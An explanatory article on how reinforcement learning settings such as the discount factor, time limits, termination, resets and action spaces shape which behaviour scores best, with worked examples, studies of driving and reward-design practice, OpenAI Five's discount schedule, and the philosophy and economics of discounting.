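# How Discount Factors, Time Limits, Termination, Resets and Action Spaces Encode a Designer's Values

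## The parts of a task definition

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) lists uses of reinforcement learning that include game-playing, traffic modeling, social media recommendations and electric power. AI companies also use it to train language models. The program is called the *agent*, the world it acts on is the *environment*, and the score it receives after each action is the *reward*.

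A *task definition* is everything that fixes what counts as doing well. It includes the reward, how much a later reward counts compared with an earlier one, how long an attempt may last, what ends it, what state the world is in when the next attempt starts, and which actions the agent has. Most discussion of what an agent will do concerns the reward, because that is where the designer writes down what counts as success, but any of these choices can change which behavior scores best. A choice that does so imposes a ranking of outcomes on the agent, called a *designer value*, whether or not the designer had a ranking in mind.

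### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. According to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), Richard Bellman's classic 1957 study of it arose from a problem about replacing equipment, so a robot that repairs machines is a fitting example.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as which part of the machine is broken and how far the repair has got. The *action space* is the set of actions the agent can take, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls "admissible". The *transition rule* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the chosen action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and a distribution over *starting states* determines where attempts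 begin. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the rewards along it add up to the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward one step away, r₂ the reward two steps away, and so on. When γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes, and when γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls an agent with γ = 0 completely myopic. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over starting states and chance events.

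In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the reward function and the discount factor together to represent the designer's preferences, ranking one trajectory above another when its return is higher. The reward function alone therefore does not fully determine the ranking. Pitis points out that nobody has established that all human preferences can be represented this way.

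### How attempts begin and end

The trajectories in that formulation run forever, but most practical tasks come in *episodes*, single attempts that run from a starting state to an end. An episode can end in two ways. *Termination* is an end defined by the task itself, such as a finished repair or a crash. Mathematically, the agent enters an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and always gives zero reward. *Truncation* is a cutoff that someone imposes for convenience on an episode that could have continued. After either, a *reset* returns the environment to a starting state. Nothing in the task itself carries the agent back, and *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) describes it as "teleported" there.

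Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain the difference between termination and truncation with a car race over a set number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the agent loses nothing by crashing just beyond it. If the finish line only truncates the episode, and the learning algorithm handles it as a truncation, the agent has reason to drive more slowly and safely, as though the race continued.

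Gymnasium is a standard software interface for these environments, and its design shows how easily such choices enter a task definition. Its function for deciding whether a state is terminal exists for practical reasons and has no counterpart in the classical mathematical description. Gymnasium also wraps environments in a time-limit tool by default. Both affect the agent's *horizon*, which is how far ahead rewards count for it. A low γ can also shorten the horizon, as a time limit can.

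Theorists often separate the environment from the task. White, for instance, assigns states, actions and transitions to the environment, and the reward and discount to the task. This separation is useful for building algorithms, but it can obscure the fact that a designer chose the action space. A robot's arm, for example, may be able to do many things that its action space leaves out. Gilbert and colleagues define the environment, including its actions, as something the designer has specified, which is a better description for finding hidden values.

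### A test for whether a setting carries a value

A setting other than the reward encodes a value judgment if changing it alone would change the best policy in a way the people affected would care about.

White ran something close to this test on a simulated taxi. The taxi loses a point on almost every step and a little more for each turn, and the penalty for turning doubles once the passenger is aboard. White kept these rewards fixed and varied the discount at pickup. With a discount of 0.1 at pickup and 0.99 everywhere else, the taxi approached the passenger from the direction that would save turns later, and finished with −7.7. With a discount of 0 at pickup, later rewards didn't count, so the taxi took the approach that lost the fewest points up to then and finished with −8.

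White then made the discount zero whenever the taxi was at the pickup platform with the passenger in it, instead of only at one moment. This taxi never delivered anyone. It picked up the passenger, drove one square away, returned to the platform and repeated this indefinitely, because each return cut off the penalties for the rest of the journey. This failure is much more serious than 0.3 points' worth of extra turning, which a passenger might not notice.

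The test concerns the best policy, which training does not always find. White also gave the taxi a single constant discount, which in theory should have led to the efficient route, but numerical imprecision led to a worse one. This taxi and the one that circles the platform both serve the passenger poorly, but this one needs more precise arithmetic, while the other needs a different task definition.

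The choice of planning horizon can affect people who don't use the system. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose horizon is too short. It may learn to slam on the brakes just before every stop sign, wearing them out and making other drivers react defensively. If the horizon is too long, the car may crawl well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles ahead, which invites road rage and accidents. These examples are hypothetical, but it seems right that the drivers behind the car have a stake in the length of the horizon.

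A companion check tests the reward itself. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine published reward functions for which the researchers could calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher. They set γ to 1 and look for faults in the reward, whereas the test above keeps the reward as it is, including any faults, to show what the other settings add.

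### A worked example: the repair robot

Suppose a robot can repair a broken machine in two ways. A quick fix takes 1 step and gives a reward of 5. A full repair takes 5 steps and gives a reward of 8 on completion. Either one ends the episode.

A reward k steps away has weight γᵏ, so the quick fix is worth 5γ and the full repair is worth 8γ⁵. The full repair is worth more when 8γ⁵ > 5γ, which simplifies to γ > (5/8)^(1/4), or about 0.889.

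| γ | Quick fix (5γ) | Full repair (8γ⁵) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 2.62 | Quick fix |
| 0.88 | 4.40 | 4.22 | Quick fix |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 4.72 | Full repair |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 7.61 | Full repair |

Lowering γ from 0.90 to 0.88 makes the robot patch the machine instead of fully repairing it, a difference the owner would presumably care about, so that change encodes a value. Raising γ from 0.90 to 0.99 is a much larger change, but it encodes no value, at least in this task, because the robot does the full repair either way. Whether a change in γ encodes a value depends on the alternatives available, so a γ that is harmless on one job may change what the robot does on another.

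At γ = 0.80, the designer could make the full repair the better choice by raising its reward above 5/0.8⁴, or about 12.2. The rewards of 5 and 8 therefore rank the two repairs only in combination with a particular γ, and don't measure what either repair is worth.

We now set γ = 1, so delay does not reduce a reward's value and the full repair scores higher, 8 to 5. We then change the other settings one at a time.

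If a time limit cuts every episode off after 4 steps, the full repair never finishes and earns 0, compared with 5 for the alternative. Raising the reward for the full repair doesn't help, because the agent would only receive it at step 5.

Suppose the robot again has 5 steps, but the episode no longer ends at the first quick fix. The reward for each job is unchanged, but the robot can now earn 25 from five quick fixes, compared with 8 from a full repair, so the best policy is to patch the same machine five times.

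A reset can remove the penalty for lasting damage. Suppose the robot can do the full repair carefully in 5 steps or carelessly in 4, and earns 8 points either way. Careless work also damages the workbench, which reduces the reward for the next job by 6 points. If the damage persists and the return covers two jobs, a careful first job leads to a return of 8 + 8 = 16 and a careless one to 8 + 2 = 10. If each job is its own episode and a reset restores the bench in between, both kinds of work earn 8. With γ even slightly below 1, careless work becomes the better choice because its reward comes a step sooner.

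Finally, if the designer removes the full repair from the action space, the quick fix wins at every γ and every price, even though the reward function still assigns 8 points to a repair the robot cannot do.

### Stating a goal and making it learnable

Designers often choose these settings to make training faster or more stable, or to let it finish, rather than to express a preference. Knox and colleagues separate discounting that belongs to the problem from discounting that helps an algorithm solve it. They take the usual view that tasks divided into episodes are undiscounted, and note that nearly all the driving papers they reviewed discounted anyway because that is accepted practice in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) say that a discount added to a task that has none is a setting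 inside the algorithm, and that researchers should measure performance without it.

This is good advice about measurement, but it doesn't change what the agent learns in training. If the repair robot trains at γ = 0.88, it learns to make quick fixes, however anyone scores it afterwards. An undiscounted score can only show that the robot earned 5 points when 8 were possible. So when the designer lowers γ to help the algorithm, they also change how the agent learns to rank repairs.

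The details that Knox and colleagues collected on ten driving projects suggest that this happens in practice. In CIRL, a system by Liang and colleagues, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian or another vehicle is 100 points, and γ is 0.9 per step of a tenth of a second. A collision five seconds ahead is 50 steps away, and 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005, so the discounted penalty is about half a point.

Two other projects, by Jaritz and colleagues and by Huegle and colleagues, both used γ = 0.99, but Jaritz's racing agent acted about 30 times a second and Huegle's agent acted once every two seconds. A reward one minute away keeps about 74% of its weight for the slower agent and roughly a hundred-millionth for the faster one. Racing may well call for a shorter view than ordinary driving, but hardly one that much shorter. It is more likely that both projects used 0.99 because it is customary, and that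 this also set how their agents ranked near and distant rewards.

Time limits are ambiguous in the same way. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of the limits in these projects exist to make training feasible and aren't part of the intended problem. In a project by Wang and colleagues, however, the agent lost 50 points for either colliding or running out of time, so the two were penalized equally, whatever the limit was for.

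The same pressure affects rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) explains that a reward given only on completion can match the designer's intent but leave an algorithm too little to learn from, while added hints speed up learning but may shift the goal. In that study's tests on simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped along facing backward or rocked in place scored about as well. The human study had only two raters, both of them authors, but the reward is plainly not measuring walking if it gives high scores for rocking in place.

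Researchers have learned to look for this problem in rewards, but they report the other settings much less carefully. Only one of the ten driving papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step length. Knox and colleagues had to write to researchers for the details missing from the other nine. Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers record all such choices, and the reasons for them, in public documents called Reward Reports, which outsiders could audit or contest in court.

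## What a discount factor does

A discount factor of 0.99 can mean at least three things. It can express a preference for getting rewards sooner. It can represent risk, as though the episode had a 1% chance of ending at every step. Or it may be there because the algorithm learns more reliably with it, and have little to do with what anyone wants from the agent. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) lists preference and risk among the reasons for discounting. It also gives a mathematical reason, which is that undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity in a task that never ends, leaving the return undefined.

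The formula is the same in every case, so readers can't tell from "γ = 0.99" in a paper which meaning the designers intended. But the meaning determines what would make 0.99 wrong. If γ represents risk, 0.99 is wrong when the real chance of ending isn't 1%, which someone could measure. If it is a learning aid, 0.99 is wrong when another value trains a better agent. If it is a preference, only an argument about what people should want can show that 0.99 is wrong.

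### Preference and risk

Suppose an agent doesn't mind waiting, but every step carries a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends and the rewards stop. The agent gets through k steps with probability γᵏ, so a reward rₖ that is k steps ahead adds γᵏrₖ to the expected total, as it does in the discounted return. Every policy therefore has the same value for this agent as for one that discounts by γ but faces no risk of termination, and the two agents have the same best policy. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, write the same result in terms of a hazard rate λ. If the hazard is constant, the agent survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), so γ = e^(−λ).

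The equivalence holds only if the risk is constant, known in advance and outside the agent's control. A car that drives slowly is less likely to crash, so its chance of crashing depends on its policy, and no single γ can represent that.

Uncertainty about the risk also breaks the equivalence. If nobody knows the hazard rate, surviving for a long time is evidence that it is low, and the agent should discount distant delays less steeply. Fedus and colleagues build on a 1998 result by Sozou, who showed that one simple form of this uncertainty gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant. This *hyperbolic discounting* fits the choices of people and animals better than a fixed γ does. Many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. An agent with a fixed γ never switches like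 this. A designer who uses a fixed γ to stand for risk therefore assumes that the risk is known exactly.

A designer can also easily count the same risk twice. The repair robot does the full repair when γ is above about 0.889, so γ = 0.90 is just high enough. Suppose the designer chose 0.90 partly to allow for breakdowns, and the simulator also makes the robot break down on 2% of steps. The effective discount factor is then 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882, which is below the threshold, so the robot switches to the quick fix.

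### Steps and seconds

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon* and is 100 at γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 on every step forever has the same return as 1/(1 − γ) undiscounted rewards of 1. If γ is the probability that the episode continues after each step, the effective horizon is also the average number of rewards the agent collects before the episode ends.

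The *half-life* is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. Solving γʰ = ½ gives h = ln 2/(−ln γ), or about 69 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the half-life or the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and a large enough reward even further away can determine what the agent does.

| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Half-life with 5-millisecond steps | Half-life with 1-second steps |
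|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 0.03 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 0.34 seconds | 69 seconds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 3.5 seconds | 11.5 minutes |

The horizon in real time depends on the length of a step as well as on γ, as the last two columns show. This is why the two driving projects had such different horizons even though both used 0.99. A robot that chooses an action every 5 milliseconds takes 200 steps a second. At γ = 0.99, it gives a reward one second away a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134.

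To keep the same discounting per second when the step length changes, the designer should use

new γ = (old γ)^(new step length / old step length).

If the robot's time step goes from 5 to 20 milliseconds, γ should go from 0.99 to 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. Leaving it at 0.99 makes the robot's horizon four times as long in seconds, and the designer may have chosen the slower controller only because it cost less. Rewards that come on every step, such as a penalty for energy use, also need adjusting. With a quarter as many steps per second, each penalty should be four times as large, or energy use will count for less relative to one-off rewards.

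### Why designers train with a lower γ than the task calls for

One reason to use a lower discount factor is that it reduces the noise in the return. Suppose every reward includes independent random noise with variance σ². The noise in a reward k steps away then adds γ²ᵏσ² to the variance of the return, and the total is σ²/(1 − γ²). That is about 50σ² at γ = 0.99 and about 5σ² at γ = 0.9. With the same number of attempts, an agent can estimate the return much more precisely at 0.9, although it is estimating a different quantity.

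Another reason is that long plans rely on many uncertain predictions. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) calls the task's own discount factor the *evaluation* factor and the one the agent plans with the *guidance* factor. The agent in the paper estimates the transition rule from limited data, then finds the best policy for that estimated model.

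They attribute the benefit of a lower guidance factor to protection against overfitting, which is when a learner fits chance patterns in its data. If the rewards are fixed, the number of policies that could be best under some transition rule depends on γ. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, and it takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Raising γ never removes a policy from this set, and close to γ = 1 the set contains most of the possible policies in a large task. Even in a small task with 10 states and two actions, it grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, a bad policy is more likely to look best by chance.

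Jiang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the agent can lose. The limit has one term for the cost of short-sightedness, which is

(γₑ − γ)R / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)),

where γₑ is the evaluation factor and R is the largest possible reward. This term falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The other term, for errors in the model, grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulates. The limit is lowest at some γ in between, which moves up with more data. It is too loose to say what γ should be. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the short-sightedness term alone permits a loss of 90R, when the highest possible return is 100R.

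The experiments agree with the theory. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and two actions each, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 trajectories of 10 steps. The evaluation factor was 0.99, but the guidance factor that worked best was on average no higher than about 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. Random tasks probably favor low values, because few choices in them have consequences that build up over a long time. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, later related the loss from a short horizon to the structure of a task's rewards and transitions.

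Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the explanation to agents that don't build a model. These agents use temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimated value of a state toward the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Amit and colleagues proved that, once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled, lowering γ from γₑ produces the same estimates as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty on the square of each value estimate. The strength of the penalty is (γₑ − γ)/(2γ), which is about 0.02 when γ is lowered from 0.99 to 0.95 and about 0.12 when it is lowered from 0.99 to 0.8. The penalty discourages large estimates, which limits the error when a state looks valuable only by chance.

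In simulated robot tasks, Amit and colleagues trained agents on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them without discounting. Values of γ around 0.99 worked best with the full 200,000 steps. With less data, lower values generally worked better, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot called Ant. Lowering γ helped less when the data covered the states unevenly. In small grid tasks, a standard penalty on the size of the learned parameters helped about as much as lowering γ.

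When data is scarce, an agent trained with a low γ can collect more undiscounted reward than one trained with a high γ. This is a good reason to use a low γ, but it weakens as data accumulates, while the agent remains short-sighted. If γ is low only to help the agent learn, it should usually rise during training.

### OpenAI Five's rising discount factor

OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system of five neural networks that played the team video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or roughly 20,000 times a game.

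While training OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO, the algorithm used to train it, was half a second.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of the horizon separately. They defined the horizon in seconds as the step length divided by 1 − γ. They took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training it with several different horizons. Longer horizons led to more wins, with diminishing gains, up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. The final setting for OpenAI Five was 840 seconds, which matches the γ of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.999841, in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019).

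Small differences between these values of γ greatly change how much winning counts at the start of a game. A victory 45 minutes away has a weight of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ at γ = 0.998, 0.002 at γ = 0.9997 and 0.04 at γ = 0.999841. The reward also included points for things like kills and gold. At γ = 0.998, almost nothing but those nearer rewards could influence an opening move, even though the purpose of the project was to win.

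OpenAI described the trade-off in similar terms, saying that control of the map brings benefits later and that a team often has to give up gold to get it. Berner and colleagues ran the horizon experiment on an agent that was already skilled, because they didn't expect a new one to plan long-term. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training at 840 seconds from the beginning would have worked. They also retrained the system from scratch with a horizon that rose from 180 to 360 seconds, and this version won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. This shows that a very strong player didn't need the longer horizon, but it doesn't show that 360 seconds is better than 840, because other settings differed too.

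### Tasks that never end

A Dota game ends, so the undiscounted total is finite and γ can in principle rise to 1. A *continuing task*, such as managing a warehouse's stock or a data center's temperature, has no natural end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting is the wrong way to define success in such tasks when the agent uses *function approximation*. Function approximation means representing the policy or value estimates with something more compact than a table, such as a neural network.

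The usual definition requires the best policy to have the highest discounted return from every state. Suppose one policy does better when the warehouse is full and another does better when it is nearly empty. An agent with a separate table entry for each state can use each policy in the states where it does better. A neural network may be unable to represent that combination, because changing its behavior in one state also changes it in others. Neither policy is then better under the definition, and there may be no best policy among those the network can represent.

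Ranking every pair of policies requires a decision about how much each state counts. One option is to measure the return from the starting states, as episodic tasks do, which gives a complete ranking. Naik and colleagues reject this option because an agent that runs forever may never see its starting states again, and the ranking would give too much importance to its early operation. Their objection is a judgment about what should matter, and someone who cares a great deal about the first year of operation could reasonably disagree.

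The alternative they favor weights each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run. If a policy earns an average reward of r̄ per step, the expected reward on every future step is also r̄, and the discounted return is

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so γ no longer affects the ranking. The ranking depends only on the *average reward*, which the agent can maximize without a discount factor.

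Common algorithms such as Q-learning don't do this, however. They choose the action with the highest estimated discounted return in the current state, so γ still affects their choices. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a delayed reward of 2. Suppose both routes take five steps and the reward of 2 comes on the fifth. Going right averages 0.4 per step and going left 0.2, but going right has the higher discounted return only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.841.

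Every task with finitely many states and actions has a threshold like this. A policy that remains best for every γ above the threshold is called *Blackwell-optimal*, and it also maximizes the average reward. The threshold depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which the designer usually doesn't know. The designer can set γ very close to 1 to try to exceed the threshold, but many algorithms become unstable there.

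When γ is below the threshold, the best policy can be to avoid the goal forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes an agent on a line of six positions with a goal at one end. Staying at the far end carries a penalty of 1 per step forever, and the five steps to the goal carry penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Without discounting, the total penalty is 15 for reaching the goal and infinite for staying away. Discounting makes the infinite total finite, as intended, but at γ = 0.9 that total is only 10, compared with about 11.4 for reaching the goal, so the best policy never goes there. This remains true up to a γ of about 0.916.

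An average over infinite time ignores any finite number of rewards or losses. A policy that burns down the warehouse on the first day therefore scores the same as one that doesn't, if both earn the same average in the long run. Blackwell optimality is stricter and can distinguish between policies with equal averages. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a method that aims for policies close to this standard, for business operations that have no episodes. It conjectures that ordinary discounting is why reinforcement learning had achieved so little in that field.

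### Rewards that work with only one discount factor

Designers usually set γ first, then adjust the reward until the agent behaves well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how much the resulting rewards depend on that γ. Of 24 practitioners they surveyed, 22 had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

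Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions, ten agents each, at γ = 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5. They ranked the reward functions by the agents' scores at each γ and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. A reward function that worked better than another at γ = 0.99 was therefore only slightly more likely than not to work better at 0.8.

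Changing γ made a very large difference for some reward functions. One gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further trials, its average score was between about 5,000 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8. Another reward function did well at γ = 0.99 and badly at γ = 0.5, so a lower γ wasn't always better.

The low correlations show that a reward function that works at one γ may fail at another, so a designer who copies a published reward function without its γ can't expect the same result. They don't show that γ changed the best policy in each case, because the scores add up performance over the whole of training and so combine how fast an agent learned with what it finally learned to do.

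Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, design an agent for this task in an hour. The participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and settings such as γ. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each participant's reward function and γ. For 53% of participants, that policy failed to do the task properly in at least one arrangement of the food and water.

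The main cause was that participants judged states one at a time. Of them, 83% ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best, being both as worst, and being only hungry or only thirsty in between, then chose rewards to match. This ranking would be enough at γ = 0, where the agent compares only immediate rewards. With a higher γ, the algorithm adds rewards up, so their sizes matter as well as their order.

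One participant set the reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards was to stay at the water and drink forever. A reward of 0.3 per step adds up to about 26 over 200 steps at γ = 0.99, while an agent that leaves for the food risks becoming thirsty as well and receiving −1 per step on the way back. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

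In a separate comparison, 15 of 22 participants had rejected a reward function that clearly outperformed their final choice under at least one standard algorithm. That comparison used fixed settings instead of the participants' own, so it shows that their choices didn't carry over to other algorithms, but it provides little evidence about γ in particular. The study also covers only one simple task. But nearly all participants added extra rewards or penalties even though the algorithms could learn from the plain score, which suggests that the habit doesn't depend on the task being hard.

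Booth and colleagues recommend specifying two rewards, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn, as Jiang and colleagues do with the discount factor. Designers could then change the second freely and still check the trained agent against the first, which stays fixed.

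## Whether a fixed discount rate can be justified

When γ represents a preference for having things sooner, that preference needs a justification. Philosophers and economists call it *pure time preference*, which means valuing a good less only because it comes later, apart from any risk that it won't come.

### The case against pure time preference

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and put it down to "weakness of the imagination". Derek Parfit argued against it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and again with the economist Tyler Cowen in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). Nobody thinks an injury matters 5% less for every mile between the victim and the person who caused it, and Parfit and Cowen saw no better reason to think it matters less for every year. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death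 next year counts as much as about 37 billion deaths 500 years from now.

Defenders of discounting usually point to something that tends to increase with time, such as the cumulative risk of extinction. Cowen and Parfit answer that people should count that factor directly. Humanity may not survive to enjoy a distant good, and that risk, rather than the date, is a reason to give the good less weight.

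Predictions also become less reliable the further ahead they reach but, as with any unknown hazard rate, this doesn't support a fixed discount. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.5%. The chance of surviving 100 years is then 56%, equivalent to a steady risk of 0.57% a year, while the chance of surviving 500 years is 30%, equivalent to only 0.24% a year.

Another defense is that people may care more about those close to them, such as their own children, than about distant descendants. Parfit partly agreed, but he thought this concern should level off at some point instead of shrinking forever, and that caring less about strangers doesn't excuse seriously harming them.

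These arguments apply only in part to a robot whose job takes an hour, since the same people receive the early and late rewards. If the user wants the robot to hurry, the designer has a reason to favor earlier rewards. A fixed penalty for each minute of delay would make that reason more explicit than γ does. The penalty would also be the same for every job, whereas the amount γ subtracts is proportional to the upcoming reward.

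### Koopmans's axioms

In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans derived discounting from conditions that a ranking of endless streams of consumption might reasonably satisfy, without arguing that people should be impatient. One condition is that small changes to a stream make only small changes to its value. Another is that the ranking of what happens in some periods doesn't depend on what happens in the others. A third, *stationarity*, is that if two streams have the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else forward doesn't change which stream is better.

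Together with some technical conditions, these give a stream the value

U = u(first period) + γ × U(the rest).

With a fixed discount factor γ, a stream that repeats the same good forever has a finite value only if γ is below 1, so an agent that must put a finite value on every endless stream has to discount.

This argument is serious, but it leaves a designer a lot of freedom. It doesn't apply to a task that always ends. A γ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.999999 both satisfy its conditions, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. The independence condition also excludes some ordinary preferences. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same food two evenings in a row. How much this diner enjoys tonight's pizza depends on last night's dinner, so no sum of separate values for each evening's food can represent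 the preference.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the price of carbon

The dispute between Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over climate policy shows how much can depend on a discount rate. Stern's 2006 review for the British government called for strong and immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus replied in 2007 that the case for immediate cuts on that scale depended on the review's very low discount rate.

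Both used the formula r = δ + ηg for the discount rate, where δ is pure time preference, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If people in 2100 are much richer, a dollar of damage hurts them less, which is a reason to discount money even when δ is zero.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
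| η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth, g | 1.3% | about 2% |
| Total rate, r | 1.4% | about 5.5% |
| Weight on welfare in 100 years, from δ alone | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Weight on a dollar of damage in 100 years, from r | 0.25 | 0.005 |

A trillion dollars of damage in 100 years is worth about $250 billion today at Stern's rate and about $5 billion at Nordhaus's. When Nordhaus put Stern's δ and η into his own climate model, without changing its climate science, the best carbon tax for 2015 rose from roughly $35 to $360 per ton of carbon.

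Pure time preference (δ) explains only part of this difference. Stern's weight on a dollar of damage is about 53 times Nordhaus's, and δ accounts for a factor of about 4. The rest comes from η and g. When Nordhaus kept δ at 0.1% but raised η until the model matched observed investment returns, the tax fell back to about its original level. He thought the total discount rate should fit how people actually save and invest. Stern thought δ was an ethical matter, and set it above zero only to allow for a small chance of extinction. Measuring market returns can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether market behavior should decide how much future people count.

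Both rates are far lower than those typically used in reinforcement learning. An agent that acts once a day with γ = 0.99 gives a reward one year away a weight of about 0.026. Nordhaus's rate of 1.5% a year corresponds to a daily γ of about 0.99996. The economic case for discounting therefore can't justify the customary 0.99 when an agent's decisions have effects over months or years.

### Time consistency

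A more modest defense of a fixed γ is that it keeps an agent from abandoning its plans. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) explains that exponential discounting keeps the relative importance of two future dates the same as they approach, so a plan that looks best today will still look best tomorrow unless the agent learns something new.

Hyperbolic discounting doesn't have this property if the agent measures every delay from the present. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, people choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31. A weight of 1/(1 + 0.2t) for a delay of t days reverses their choice as the day approaches:

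| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of $110 one day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | Either |
| 0 | 100 | 91.7 | $100 |

With a fixed daily γ of 0.95, the $110 is always worth 4.5% more than the $100, so the person waits. With γ = 0.9, the $110 is always worth 1% less than the $100, so the person never plans to wait.

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only consistent kind if the weight on a reward depends only on its delay. Lattimore and Hutter extended this to weights that also change with the agent's age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at date t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

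d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for every date t from k onward.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change any ranking, so an agent whose weights at time k are a multiple of its weights at time 1 still agrees with the plans it made at time 1. If the weights depend only on delay, this consistency requires each extra step of delay to multiply the weight by the same factor, which is Strotz's result.

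The general condition allows much more than a fixed γ. An agent is consistent if it counts every reward equally up to a fixed date, or if it gives a reward at date t a weight of 1/t². The second agent values the next reward at 25% of the present one at date 1, and at 98% at date 100. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes this kind of agent, which becomes more far-sighted with age without changing its plans. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its theory to discount sequences beyond the usual fixed γ.

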